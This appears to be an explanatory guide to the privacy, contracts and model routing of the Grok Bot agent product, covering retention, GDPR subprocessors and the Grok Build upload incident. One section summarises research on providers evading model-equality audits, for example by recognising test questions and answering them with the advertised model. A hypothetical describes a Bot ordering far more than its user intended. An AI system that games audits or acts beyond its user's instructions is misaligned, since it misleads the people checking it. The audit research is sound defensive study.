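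SpaceX also has a strategic interest in promoting its own model. The market research firm IDC (2026) argued on 3 September that OpenAI's withdrawal gave SpaceX a stronger incentive to combine Cursor's software with Grok. So far, the evidence does not show SpaceX acting on this interest at users' expense. It was using Claude by early September, and on 7 October a member of the Grok Bot team said that every Bot ran on Claude Opus 5.5, which would be an unlikely choice for a company intent on promoting Grok. But SpaceX could later replace Claude, and customers who approved Grok Bot for Claude's quality would have no reliable way to tell.

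### Can a customer detect the model from its answers?

A related problem arises when a service sells access to one model and secretly provides another. To detect this, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave the same prompts to a commercial service and a trusted copy of the model, then tested statistically whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the alterations they tried. They then applied it to 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that did not match the models Meta had released. A provider may have compressed the model to save money, so a mismatch does not necessarily mean fraud.

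A provider that wants to avoid detection can make its model much harder to identify. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested existing methods against providers that compressed a model, replaced it only for some requests, or recognised test questions and used the advertised model to answer them. Methods that rely on the text of answers had serious limits, especially when the change was subtle. Checking the probabilities that a model assigns to each token worked better, but many services do not reveal them. The paper also discusses secure hardware that can prove which model it ran, but only the provider can install it.

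*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers of well-known models. It identified 17 that researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and audited three of them in detail. In 45.83% of its fingerprint tests, which look for patterns characteristic of a particular model, the audit could not confirm that the service was providing the model it advertised. On some tasks, performance differed from that of the official service by up to 47.21%.

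These methods transfer poorly to Grok Bot. They test a claim, such as "this is Llama", but Grok Bot does not identify the model that is answering, so a customer would have to compare its answers with those of every plausible model. The researchers could also control what each model received, whereas Grok Bot adds instructions, memories and material from apps that the customer cannot fully see or reproduce. The final answer may combine the output of several models, and the app is not known to reveal token probabilities.

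Routing creates another difficulty, because even a perfect detector can only identify providers that receive the test requests. Suppose Grok Bot sends 5% of requests, chosen at random, to a certain provider. A customer who tests 20 requests has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of never reaching that provider. A 95% chance of reaching it at least once requires 59 tests. Real routing depends on the task, so simple test questions could all go to a small model while confidential contracts go to a large one.

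Asking the Bot which model it is using is easier but unreliable, because a model can be wrong about its own identity, and the model that answers may not be the one that read the attachment. A company could still run the same harmless tasks every week to notice sudden changes in quality. If the results shift, it can give Cursor the date and specific examples, and Cursor can look up the model in its records.

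## Checking the promises on retention and training

A customer who cannot exclude a model provider, or find out which one read a document, has to rely on promises that apply to all of them. Cursor promises that nobody will train AI models on customer data when Privacy Mode is on, and that model providers will not keep prompts or outputs under its zero data retention agreements. Both promises have exceptions, and neither limits what Cursor itself stores. Cursor stores a lot of data for Grok Bot.

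### What Privacy Mode prevents

Privacy Mode is a setting in the user's Cursor account that mainly concerns training, in which a company adjusts a model using example data. The model can later reproduce fragments of that data for other people.

Cursor first built Privacy Mode for its code editor, but xAI wrote on 23 November that the setting also covers Grok Bot. A Cursor staff member had given a fuller answer soon after the launch, replying to yu-iskw's post *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account* on Cursor's forum. The staff member said that with Privacy Mode on, neither Cursor nor any model provider, including xAI, trains on Grok Bot data.

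The November copy of Cursor's help page *Privacy and data* is much less clear. In it, Cursor directly asks whether Privacy Mode stops xAI from training on Grok Bot data, but does not answer yes or no. Cursor wrote only that the setting protects code in the editor and that Grok Bot is "a separate product surface with its own data flows".

The evidence suggests that the no-training promise covers Grok Bot, because xAI's statement is recent and specific to that product. But xAI did not specify which companies' training it was ruling out, and SpaceXAI develops models and belongs to the group that owns Cursor. A firm should ask Cursor to confirm in writing that the promise binds SpaceXAI.

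Individuals can turn Privacy Mode on or off for themselves. In an organisation, the team's setting applies to members while they belong to the team, and an administrator can stop them from changing it. Privacy Mode is on by default for Enterprise teams. The help page is inconsistent about self-serve Teams, because one answer describes Privacy Mode as the default for all teams and another mentions only Enterprise, so a Teams administrator should check the setting.

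In June 2026, Cursor's *Security* page explained how the editor enforced the setting. Each request carried a label, and Cursor sent private and non-private requests to separate sets of servers. The private servers logged no content by default, and Cursor treated unlabeled requests as private. This design makes accidental leaks less likely. But Cursor published the explanation before Grok Bot existed, and xAI's security page for Grok Bot has no comparable explanation.

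### What happens when Privacy Mode is off

With Privacy Mode off, Cursor may store prompts, code and records of what the user does, and train its own models on them. In June, Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* also allowed some companies that run models for Cursor, such as Fireworks and Together AI, to temporarily store inputs and outputs to improve performance.

Cursor may also share prompts with a model's developer when the user "explicitly" selects that developer's model, unless the account dates from before 15 October 2025. Cursor wrote this rule before Grok Bot launched. Grok Bot users cannot select a model, so it is unclear whether this sharing ever applies to them.

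Turning the setting on later may not undo earlier training. Cursor warned in June that if it had already trained a model on a user's data, it would not immediately retrain that model when the user deleted their account. It would exclude the data only from future models.

Even with the setting on, a few kinds of data can be used for training. Cursor's *Privacy Policy*, which covers individual users, makes exceptions for conversations flagged for security review and those a user reports, for example as feedback. Cursor may store the whole exchange with the feedback. Someone who complains about a bad summary of a confidential contract could therefore leave Cursor with a copy of the contract.

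The policy is stricter about Google data. Cursor promises not to train on content from Google apps that a user connects through Google's sign-in process. The promise may not apply when a Bot opens Gmail in the hosted computer's browser, because the user has not connected Gmail through that process.

The policy also lets Cursor share individuals' personal data with companies under the same ownership, for uses consistent with the policy. Since August, those companies have included SpaceX.

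### Why the older no-storage mode blocks Grok Bot

Some Cursor customers are still on an earlier setting, Privacy Mode (Legacy), under which Cursor stores no code. Under the current mode, providers keep nothing, but Cursor may store some code to run its features, according to a Cursor email quoted in the forum thread *Sharing code in new privacy mode*.

Grok Bot needs storage because it keeps conversations, files and logins between tasks. For this reason, xAI did not support Legacy mode as of 23 November, and Grok Bot stays off for teams that use that mode.

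A software firm on Legacy mode might want to switch modes so that its sales staff can use Bots. The setting applies to the whole team, so switching would also end the no-storage promise for its programmers' code. Separate Cursor teams might avoid that, but the firm should check with Cursor before switching.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Under a zero data retention agreement, a provider processes a request, returns the answer and keeps neither. On its 23 November page, xAI wrote that Grok Bot follows Cursor's existing agreements with providers and "adds no separate control".

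According to a diagram on that page, providers do not retain data "with Privacy Mode on", but the text below the diagram omits this condition. Zero data retention may not apply to users who have turned Privacy Mode off.

The main exception is flagged data. Providers may automatically check data for abuse and store anything flagged so they can investigate it. xAI does not state how long they keep it. Legitimate work can also be flagged, such as when a security firm asks a Bot to summarise a report on malware. The firm may never learn that a provider kept the report.

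Some exceptions come from the law. According to *Our commitment to zero data retention*, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, even for customers with zero data retention, because US law requires it to report such material. OpenAI says other leading providers have the same duty.

A few models fall outside the agreements. Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance* lists Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and another Cursor copy of the document adds Fable 5.2. Anthropic stores everything customers send to and receive from these models so that software and staff can check it for harmful use, but does not train on it. In June, Anthropic set the minimum storage period at 30 days, with longer storage for safety investigations and legal duties. The rule applies even when a customer uses the model through another company's cloud platform, according to Anthropic's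 *Covered Models*.

Cursor requires an administrator to approve Fable, and that approval accepts these storage terms for the whole team. Individuals and self-serve Teams with Privacy Mode off needed no approval because Fable 5 was on by default, according to Cursor's *Claude Fable 5*. A reply in the forum thread *Question about Claude Fable 5 retention and impact on other models* adds that the 30-day rule affects only requests sent to Fable.

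Cursor does not list Claude Opus 5.5 among these models, so its zero data retention agreement should cover Opus. It is unknown whether Grok Bot ever uses Fable, with or without a team's approval, so this is worth asking Cursor.

A retention promise can also weaken when a new model arrives. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* reports that Anthropic introduced the storage rule with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 even though it had zero data retention agreements with several business customers. In May, Cursor told users that providers never stored their code when Privacy Mode was on. By November, the help page's definition of Privacy Mode promised only that nobody would train on users' code, and a separate answer described models that require storage. In Grok Bot, a change of model could bring new storage terms without users noticing.

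### What the providers' own terms add

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* support the promise about training. They bar Anthropic from training on business customers' content and require it to keep that content confidential, with access only for staff and advisers who need it. Anthropic must also destroy the content promptly on request, except for backups and anything the law requires it to keep. The terms set no fixed retention period, but Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a workspace* suggests that 30 days is normal for businesses without zero data retention.

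These rights belong to Anthropic's customer, which for a Grok Bot request is presumably Cursor. A firm that wants Anthropic to destroy a document would have to ask through Cursor. Cursor may also have negotiated nonstandard terms.

The evidence that zero data retention agreements cover Midjourney and Suno is much weaker. Cursor's June supplier list mentions such agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Fireworks. Midjourney and Suno are not on the list, but it dates from four months before Musk named them. None of the later Cursor and xAI privacy pages discussed here shows that Cursor's agreements cover either company.

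Cursor's trust portal lists its current sub-processors. Even if both companies are on the list, the customer still has to ask how long each one keeps prompts, whether it trains on them and whether its staff can read them.

| Recipient of a Grok Bot request | Training | Storage | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for most Claude models | No | None, except flagged data | Possible for flagged data |
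| Anthropic, for Claude Fable, if Grok Bot uses it | No | At least 30 days | Yes, for safety |
| SpaceXAI | No, with Privacy Mode on | None, except flagged data, under the agreement Cursor listed in June | Possible for flagged data |
| Midjourney or Suno, if Grok Bot uses them | No documented promise from Cursor | No documented promise from Cursor | No documented promise from Cursor |

Until Cursor answers those questions, the cautious assumption is that Midjourney and Suno keep what they receive and may train on it.

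### What Cursor keeps

Even if every provider discards a request immediately, Cursor keeps the Grok Bot conversation until the user deletes the Bot or the account, according to its privacy policy. Team administrators can instead set a retention period of 30 to 365 days, after which Cursor automatically deletes messages and attachments.

Files and logins are stored on the hosted computer's durable disk, which keeps its data when the machine shuts down or Cursor replaces it. An idle computer goes to sleep with its contents intact. "Reset" is less thorough than it sounds because it builds a new computer from the saved data.

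The table combines xAI's pages of 12 and 23 November with Cursor's undated privacy policy and help page.

| Action | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a Bot | Nothing | The Bot stays active and keeps its history |
| Delete a Bot | Its profile, conversation and routines | Files and logins on the hosted computer |
| Reset the computer | Installed programs | Saved files, logins and all conversations |
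| Terminate a member's computer (Enterprise) | Work in progress | The durable disk |
| Disconnect Google | The tokens that give access to the account | Google content already in conversations |
| Delete the account | Bots, chats, hosted computer and connections, within 30 days | Files on the user's own machine |

Deleting a file may not remove it permanently. xAI advises users to remove sensitive files from the Bot's workspace when a project ends. But Cursor's *Grok Bot computer* explains that Grok Bot keeps a durable copy of the computer's data and restores from it when the computer reopens, so deleted files "usually come back". This helps when someone deletes a file by accident, but it is a problem if Lena, the furniture seller, deletes an exported customer list and expects it to be gone.

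Cursor does not explain when a deletion reaches the durable copy. For files containing personal data, it tells users to ask support to delete them and to give their account email, the Bot's name and a description of the files. Lena should do that, and check after the computer's next restart that the list has not returned.

Data may also remain in backups. Cursor makes daily encrypted backups of the systems that run its service and copies them to a separate site. xAI does not specify whether these include the contents of users' disks. In June, Cursor said that it keeps some backups for up to 30 days, which is why it allows that long to finish deleting an account.

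Cursor's data processing agreement also requires the company to delete or return a business customer's data within 30 days of a written instruction after the service ends. The 30 days run from the instruction, so a firm can avoid delay by sending it when it cancels.

Individuals have to delete their whole Cursor account, because they cannot delete Grok Bot separately. That also erases their history in the coding product.

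### The Grok Build incident of July 2026

Grok Build is SpaceXAI's coding assistant, which developers run on their own computers by typing commands. On 12 July, a month before Grok Bot launched, the independent researcher cereblab (2026) showed in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* that Grok Build was uploading far more than users had reason to expect. The researcher used a tool to intercept and decrypt its internet traffic, and put fake passwords and unique marker phrases in the test projects so that they could be recognised in that traffic.

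When Grok Build read a file of passwords, it sent them unmasked to the model and also put them in an archive for storage. Separately, it uploaded the entire repository, meaning all the project's files and their change history. In one test, cereblab told Grok Build to reply "OK" and open no files. The captured upload still contained the marker from an unopened file, and a test on a second project gave the same result.

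A larger test used a 12 GB repository of random data. Before cereblab stopped recording, about 5.1 GB had gone to a Google storage area that SpaceXAI controlled, and only 192 KB had gone to the model. Axios described the 192 KB as what the coding task required, but cereblab had not recorded the prompt, so the test can't confirm this.

Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not affect the uploads, and the server still reported them to the program as enabled. Cereblab did not show that SpaceXAI trained on the data, or test whether the program also uploaded files that developers had set Git, the tool that records changes, to ignore.

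Other users reported similar behaviour. One, wetlink, found 339 queued uploads in the program's logs, including some from a session that covered a whole home directory. In *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, Willison (2026) quotes a user who said the tool had uploaded access keys, a password manager's database and personal photos. According to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*, xAI had marketed the tool as one that did not transmit code.

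SpaceXAI stopped the uploads within about a day by changing a setting on its servers, so users did not have to install anything. On 13 July, it said it never retained code from customers with zero data retention agreements. Cereblab had used ordinary consumer accounts, so its tests neither support nor contradict that claim. Also on 13 July, Musk promised that all user data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted".

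The company also added a privacy command, which in cereblab's test changed what SpaceXAI would retain but did not block what the program sent. By 15 July, the company had published the program's source code, but Willison had seen no official explanation for the uploads. According to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), xAI added a description of Grok Build's retention settings and consent screen to its security FAQ on 28 July.

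Cereblab noted on 14 July that the deletion had not yet been confirmed as complete. Axios reported that it was unclear how many users were affected, whether anyone had accessed the data and how customers could verify its removal. Developers whose passwords had been uploaded still had to change them, because someone could have seen them before the deletion.

### How far the lesson carries to Grok Bot

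SpaceXAI's record is relevant because it also built the Grok Bot app. But the incident is not evidence that Cursor has broken its Privacy Mode promises, because Grok Build is a different product that SpaceXAI ran under its own consumer terms before SpaceX bought Cursor.

The "Improve the model" setting failed to stop the uploads. It was about training, and SpaceXAI may have honoured it in that sense, but users who thought it would keep their code on their computers misunderstood it. Privacy Mode could mislead people in a similar way, because a Grok Bot user can have it on while Cursor stores months of conversations and files.

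Grok Bot would also be harder to check than Grok Build, which cereblab could watch because it ran on cereblab's own machine. With Grok Bot, the same method would show only what the app exchanges with Cursor, not the requests Cursor sends to model providers. Enterprise customers can inspect those requests through inference hooks, but they can't see what a provider keeps afterwards and depend on contracts and outside audits for that.

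### Settings an individual user should check

The order matters because the first few settings determine what happens to the data from the first task. Menu names for Grok Bot come from xAI's page of 23 November.

1. Check which Cursor account Grok Bot is signed in to. An employer's privacy settings do not protect work done in a personal account.
2. In the Cursor editor, open Cursor Settings, choose General and turn Privacy Mode on. If the account uses Legacy mode, decide whether Grok Bot is worth giving up the no-storage promise.
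3. Read any question about data sharing that appears while setting up Grok Bot. xAI says some of these choices are part of that process.
4. In Cursor's dashboard, see whether the account has accepted data retention for the Claude Fable models. Leave it unapproved unless there is a reason to use them.
5. In Grok Bot, go to Settings, Computer, Your computer. Choose "Never allow" for running commands on that machine unless a Bot needs its files.
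6. Review the connected apps and remove any that the Bots do not need. Revoke their access in the other service's settings too.
7. When a project ends, pause its routines, sign out of websites on the hosted computer and remove the files. Then delete the Bot instead of hiding it, and ask Cursor's support to delete any sensitive files that might return.

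## Checking the contract and data protection law

Most Grok Bot customers have a contract with Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, even though SpaceXAI built the app and Anthropic may run the model. No setting lets customers exclude a provider, so they have to rely largely on the contract for that control. The contract consists of several documents, which vary depending on how the customer signed up.

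### Which documents apply to whom

Cursor's *Master Services Agreement* is the first document for a business customer to check. The version of 12 November 2026 covers companies that sign up online as well as those that sign an order form. It incorporates a data processing agreement, the contract that European law requires when one company handles personal data for another. Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms*, as of 24 November, add rules for the app without changing the contracting party. If the documents conflict, the order form prevails, then the data processing agreement, then the master agreement, then everything else. A concession in an order form therefore overrides the standard terms on Cursor's website.

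An individual with a Cursor plan accepts Cursor's Terms of Service and privacy policy. Cursor added the Grok Bot Terms to its Terms of Service on 4 September, more than three weeks after the launch, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). The privacy policy does not apply to accounts that an employer provides, according to a passage quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. The difference between individual and business accounts grew on 1 October, when Cursor removed its statement that it does not sell personal data or share it for targeted advertising (ConductAtlas, *Subprocessor List Availability*). The removal doesn't prove that Cursor does either, but individuals no longer have that statement, while business customers still have restrictions on both in their data processing agreement.

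Someone who links a SuperGrok subscription to a Cursor account has two contracts. Linking only adds Grok Bot usage to the Cursor account, according to Cursor's *Link SuperGrok for Grok Bot* (31 October), and Cursor's staff told yu-iskw that data handling follows that account. A client's letter pasted into a Bot chat therefore falls under Cursor's documents, while the same letter pasted into the ordinary Grok chatbot falls under the consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) of Grok's maker, now called SpaceXAI. Those terms, dated 27 October, give the company a perpetual right to use what people submit for any purpose, although users can opt out of model training. The link is permanent, so an employee who links a personal subscription to a work account can't move it after changing jobs.

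The position of companies with Grok Business seats is less clear. Their staff sign in with a Grok account, and the Grok Bot Terms define the provider only as "the entity providing Grok Bot" under the customer's agreement. SpaceXAI's standard business contract is the enterprise version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which includes SpaceXSI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026). The addendum, in force since 22 September, allows customers to submit personal data only through a programming interface with zero data retention. Grok Bot does not meet that condition because it stores conversations and files. If the addendum governed Grok Bot, a company would commit a material breach by giving a Bot its customer list.

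| Customer | Documents for Grok Bot data | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Business with a Cursor account | Master agreement, data processing agreement, Grok Bot Terms | Any different wording in the order form |
| Individual with a Cursor plan | Terms of Service, privacy policy, Grok Bot Terms | If the data belongs to an employer, the employer probably has no data processing agreement covering it |
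| Individual who links SuperGrok | The same Cursor documents | SpaceXAI's consumer terms still govern the Grok chatbot |
| Company with Grok Business seats | Unclear | Written confirmation that Anysphere's data processing agreement applies |

Using a bot made by a stranger may subject the user to additional terms. SpaceXAI's *Third-party bot terms* apply its Terms of Service to the use of such bots and make the user responsible for having read the bot's description. A Cursor customer should find out whether these terms apply to them before adding a shared bot.

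Anysphere's master agreement for Cursor lets SpaceXAI LLC and other sister companies rely on its liability limits against the customer, but expressly places no obligations on them. Anysphere also promises not to train AI models on a business customer's data, or let any third party do so, without the customer's explicit agreement. The contract does not define "third party" and calls sister companies "affiliates", so it is unclear whether the ban covers training by SpaceXAI.

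### Who is responsible for what a Bot does

Cursor's terms for Grok Bot make the customer responsible for a Bot's actions "whether or not such actions were intended, anticipated, or authorized", except for loss directly caused by the provider's gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The terms describe approval prompts and automated review as "aids only", and Cursor accepts no liability for actions they fail to stop.

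If a Bot orders 500 chairs from one of Lena's suppliers when she wanted 50, whether she has to pay depends on her dealings with the supplier. Under the terms, she has no claim against Cursor unless it was grossly negligent or acted deliberately.

Customers must also arrange "appropriate human review" before a Bot sends messages outside the company, spends money, deletes data, changes permissions or makes legal commitments. In SpaceXAI's launch post, however, an employee praised a routine for running without verification or review. A customer who copied that practice for invoices could be in breach.

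For phone calls, the customer is the legal caller, must already have the consent of the person called, and must compensate Cursor for any claims that result. For meetings, the customer must give the required notices and obtain consent from everyone present.

These exclusions do not limit Cursor's duties on personal data. If intruders copied Lena's customer list from Cursor's servers, the data processing agreement would apply, and Cursor would have to notify her within 48 hours to the extent that privacy law requires it. Cursor's duties are less certain if her Bot emailed the list to the wrong person. Cursor could say she had authorised this, while Lena could argue that the Bot had processed personal data against her instructions.

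Even when Cursor is liable, the master agreement caps most claims at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A firm that paid $20,000 could recover no more than that for an ordinary data breach, even if notifying its clients cost $200,000. Texas law applies, and disputes go to courts in two Texas counties unless the law of the customer's country forbids it.

The product documentation is a weak basis for a claim. Under the Grok Bot Terms, the documentation creates no commitment that any feature, configuration or model will remain available. The master agreement includes a promise that the service will perform substantially as documented, and that agreement probably outranks the Grok Bot Terms, so a customer could still argue that the documentation is binding. Putting the important promises in the order form is easier than relying on that argument.

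### How Article 28 works

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies established in the EU and to many outside it that sell to people there. The UK has a very similar version. Under both, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A business that gives its customer records to a Bot is normally the controller, and Anysphere is its processor.

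Article 28 sets out what the two must do. The Cursor terms below come from a February 2026 version of Cursor's *Data Processing Addendum*, which predates Grok Bot, so customers should compare them with the version they accepted.

1. The controller and processor sign a contract that describes the data, the people it concerns and the purpose. Cursor's description lists only one group of people, the customer's authorised users. Lena's 200 table buyers are not users of anything, so a firm in her position should ask Cursor to add customers, suppliers and job applicants.
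2. The controller authorises subprocessors in writing, either one by one or through a general authorisation. Cursor relies on a general authorisation for the companies on its online list.
3. Under a general authorisation, the processor informs the controller before it adds or replaces a subprocessor. Cursor promises 30 business days' notice, about six weeks, and gives it by updating the list.
4. The controller can object. Cursor requires documented grounds related to confidentiality, security or legal compliance. If the two sides cannot settle the matter within 30 days, the customer can end the affected part of the service and get a refund for the unused period.
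5. The processor passes the same data protection duties to each subprocessor and remains liable if one fails. Cursor promises both. The chain can continue, because Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* gives Anthropic a general authorisation to use subprocessors of its own.

The notice in step 3 is easy to miss. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, wrote in its 2021 guidelines on controllers and processors that a processor must actively point out each change, and that giving the customer access to a list is not enough. Unless Cursor's portal sends alerts, the customer has to check the list. A monthly check would find every ordinary change with at least ten days left to object.

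Urgent changes are harder to reconcile with the law. After a security incident or service disruption, Cursor can switch subprocessors immediately and give notice up to ten business days later. By then a new company may have received the data, and the customer can object only to any further use of it.

Customers can use the notice period to check whether their data went to Midjourney or Suno too soon. If Cursor had first listed either company on 7 October, the day of Musk's announcement, the ordinary notice period would have run until at least 18 November. A customer whose data went to that company before then could ask Cursor why the change was urgent. This check doesn't apply if the company was already on the list, or if the data left through a connector or website.

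### Applying it to a changing set of vendors

xAI guarantees no fixed set of vendors for Grok Bot. That sounds incompatible with a law that requires customers to authorise subprocessors, but it need not be. If the list is complete and the customer has authorised everyone on it, moving a request from Claude to Gemini adds no new subprocessor. Cursor worked this way before Grok Bot. In its March 2026 supplier list, Cursor explained that some background and summarising tasks could go to Google whichever provider the user had selected.

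The argument depends on the list being complete. xAI says each request goes either to one of SpaceXAI's own models or to an outside provider on the list, which does not establish that SpaceXAI itself is listed. European law treats companies in the same group as separate, so SpaceXAI must still be authorised as Anysphere's subprocessor despite their joint ownership. Cursor listed xAI in March, but a customer should check that the current entry covers Grok Bot.

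The list should also cover services other than models. In April, Cursor named Exa as a recipient of web search requests from its coding product. Exa could plausibly also be the unnamed company behind Grok Bot's web search, but Cursor would have to confirm this.

In *Opinion 22/2024*, adopted in October 2024, the European Data Protection Board concluded that a controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and subprocessor in the chain readily available. The controller can rely on the information its processor provides and does not have to read every contract in the chain. But it must follow up if that information looks incomplete or wrong, and check more thoroughly when the risk to people is higher.

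In its agreement, Cursor promises notice only of subprocessors that it appoints, so a company hired by one of its model providers may not appear on Cursor's list. SpaceXSI gives its customers 15 days' notice of a new subprocessor. If its contract with Cursor sets the same period, Cursor could not give its own customers six weeks' notice of that change.

Even a complete list of providers doesn't show which one received a particular person's data. This is a problem when someone uses their right to see their data. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can generally demand the actual names of the recipients. If a table buyer asks Lena which AI company read the notes about him, she can name only the companies that might have. She would need Cursor to search its records, and the data processing agreement requires Cursor to give reasonable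 help with such requests.

A general authorisation is often enough for a firm that uses only its own customers' data and hasn't promised them stricter limits. It may not be enough for a firm that handles data for clients. Suppose a payroll bureau's contract allows it to share a client's data only with Microsoft. The client is the controller, the bureau is the processor, and Cursor would be a new subprocessor. The bureau breaches the contract when an employee pastes one of the client's payslips into a Bot chat, whichever model generates the reply.

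Even if the client had approved Cursor and Anthropic by name, the bureau could not keep the payslip from reaching other providers or prove where it went. The bureau should raise this with its Cursor account team before anyone uses the app, because objecting afterwards would not undo the breach. Promises to keep designs or source code confidential can create the same problem, even when the GDPR does not apply because no personal data is involved.

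Objecting to a subprocessor also has limited practical value. Cursor may offer a different subprocessor or extra safeguards, but no documented setting removes a provider for a single customer, so the customer would probably have to stop using Grok Bot. Customers should ask whether they could still keep Cursor's code editor, since the right to leave covers only the "affected portion" of the service.

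The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would change matters such as the definition of personal data and the deadline for reporting breaches, but not the Article 28 procedure. Parliament and national governments can amend the proposal, so a reviewer should check the text in force before signing the contract.

### Data residency and European data

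Cursor first documented a US-only data residency programme in July 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026). The programme did not cover Grok Bot, which did not exist yet. By 12 November, xAI said the programme covered Grok Bot for customers who enrol.

As of 23 November, only Enterprise customers could enrol. Cursor enables the programme team by team, which it says can take up to two weeks, and adds 10% to the price of eligible models. Once the programme is enabled, inference (running the model), processing and storage for Grok Bot, including backups, stay in the country.

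Several exceptions matter to a company that has promised to keep a client's data in the United States. Connected apps and web search have their own regions. Cursor's sign-in provider is outside the programme, and Cursor cannot guarantee the region for links shared outside the team. If a Bot copies a file to a connected app with servers in Ireland, the file leaves the country without Cursor breaking its own commitment.

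For a German firm, US-only processing guarantees that personal data leaves the EU. The GDPR allows this if the firm has a legal basis for the transfer. Cursor's agreement provides two main options:

- Standard contractual clauses are terms written by the European Commission that bind the recipient abroad. The exporter must also assess whether US law would undermine them.
- The EU-US Data Privacy Framework allows transfers to American companies that have certified under it. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, but the challenger appealed. A customer should look up Anysphere and each model provider in the public register.

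Enrolment would not replace either option, and US courts and agencies could still obtain the data. Under the European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion, the controller is also responsible for transfers further down the chain. The firm should therefore get a map showing which company receives the data, in which country and on what legal basis.

Cursor offers EU and UK coverage on request, but only for inference, and does not say whether this includes Grok Bot. Even if Grok Bot is included, its hosted computer and files remain in the United States, so a company that must keep data in Europe cannot use Grok Bot for that data.

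### Health data and other restricted information

In the US, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires a clinic or health insurer to have a business associate agreement with a supplier before the supplier handles patient information on its behalf. The supplier needs a similar agreement with any subcontractor that receives the information. A zero data retention agreement does not replace either of these. A clinic that wanted a Bot to reschedule appointments would need a business associate agreement with Anysphere, and Anysphere would need one with every model provider that might process the request.

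Cursor's standard contract, the master agreement of 12 November, bars customers from sending data regulated by HIPAA, and the Grok Bot Terms do not lift the ban. The cap on damages does not apply to a customer who breaks this rule. An office manager who pastes a patient's letter into Grok Bot could therefore create both a regulatory problem and uncapped liability under the contract.

A clinic should keep patient information out of Grok Bot unless Cursor signs a business associate agreement that expressly overrides the ban and covers every model provider. The clinic could use records that meet HIPAA's de-identification standard, but removing the patient's name is not enough. HIPAA does not stop patients from giving a Bot their own medical bills, although they should check Cursor's terms.

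The ban also covers other data with special legal protection, including data covered by the payment card security standard and a US financial privacy law. It is unclear how this fits with Vault, where the app invites users to save cards. The data processing agreement separately forbids "sensitive or special category" data, which under the GDPR includes data about health, religion and trade union membership. This would include Lena's sales notes about a buyer's illness, and could include a sick note in an HR folder or a CV that mentions work for a union.

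### What the certificates show

Cursor's security page of 31 August listed ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates and a SOC 2 Type II report. xAI confirmed on 23 November that the two ISO certificates cover Grok Bot. It did not mention the AIUC-1 certificate or the SOC 2 report, so customers should ask whether those cover it too.

ISO/IEC 27001 covers how an organisation manages information security, such as how it assesses risks and assigns responsibility. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the same things for the AI that a company builds and operates. An outside auditor has therefore found that Anysphere has a working system for both. This is useful evidence because Grok Bot is only a few months old and has little track record.

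The certificates do not show that a given use complies with the GDPR or HIPAA, or which model received a document. They also do not cover the systems of Anthropic, Midjourney or any other provider. Cursor says it reviews each subprocessor every year, so a provider could change its practices months before the next review. A SOC 2 Type II report is often more informative because it describes specific controls and how they worked over a period. The reviewer should read its scope, its dates and any failures the auditor found.

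### Rights in images and music

The master agreement gives the customer Anysphere's rights in whatever the service produces, but those rights may offer little protection for a picture or song. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that a prompt alone generally does not make the user an author, so competitors may be free to copy the result. The output could also infringe someone else's copyright. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. The major record companies sued Suno in June 2024. Warner Music settled in November 2025, leaving Universal Music and Sony Music in the case. Anyone planning to publish such output should check for later rulings or settlements. Cursor promises to defend customers against infringement claims, but excludes material "not created by Anysphere", including third-party services. Cursor could argue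 that the exclusion applies to a Midjourney image or a Suno track, so a company that wants to use either in advertising should get explicit cover first.

### Questions for the Cursor account team

Apart from Cursor's own updates, only a document signed by both sides can amend the master agreement. A forum reply or a salesperson's assurance does not change it, so answers that the customer depends on should go into the order form or a signed amendment.

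1. Which company provides Grok Bot to us, and which data processing agreement applies?
2. Does the ban on training without our consent bind SpaceXAI as well as outside providers?
3. Which companies on the current subprocessor list can receive Grok Bot data? For each, please give its task, its country and the date you added it.
4. Are SpaceXAI, Midjourney, Suno and your web search supplier on that list? Does it include the subprocessors that your model providers use?
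5. Do Midjourney and Suno keep our prompts, train on them or let staff read them?
6. Will you exclude the providers we name from all our Grok Bot requests? If not, can we cancel Grok Bot and keep the rest of Cursor?
7. Will you email us before you add a subprocessor, including in urgent cases?
8. Can you tell us which providers received a particular user's requests on a particular date, and how long do you keep that record?
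9. Will you amend the description of processing to include our customers, suppliers and job applicants? May we submit any special category data?
10. What is the legal basis for each transfer out of Europe, and is EU or UK inference available for Grok Bot?
11. If we enrol in US data residency, which models can Grok Bot use, and which of its features are excluded?
12. Will you sign a business associate agreement, and do you have one with every model provider that could receive our data?
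13. Do the SOC 2 report and AIUC-1 certificate cover Grok Bot? Does the contract treat any part of the product as a beta service, for which you accept no liability?
14. Does your promise to defend us against copyright claims cover images and music from outside models?

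## Setting and testing the controls that exist

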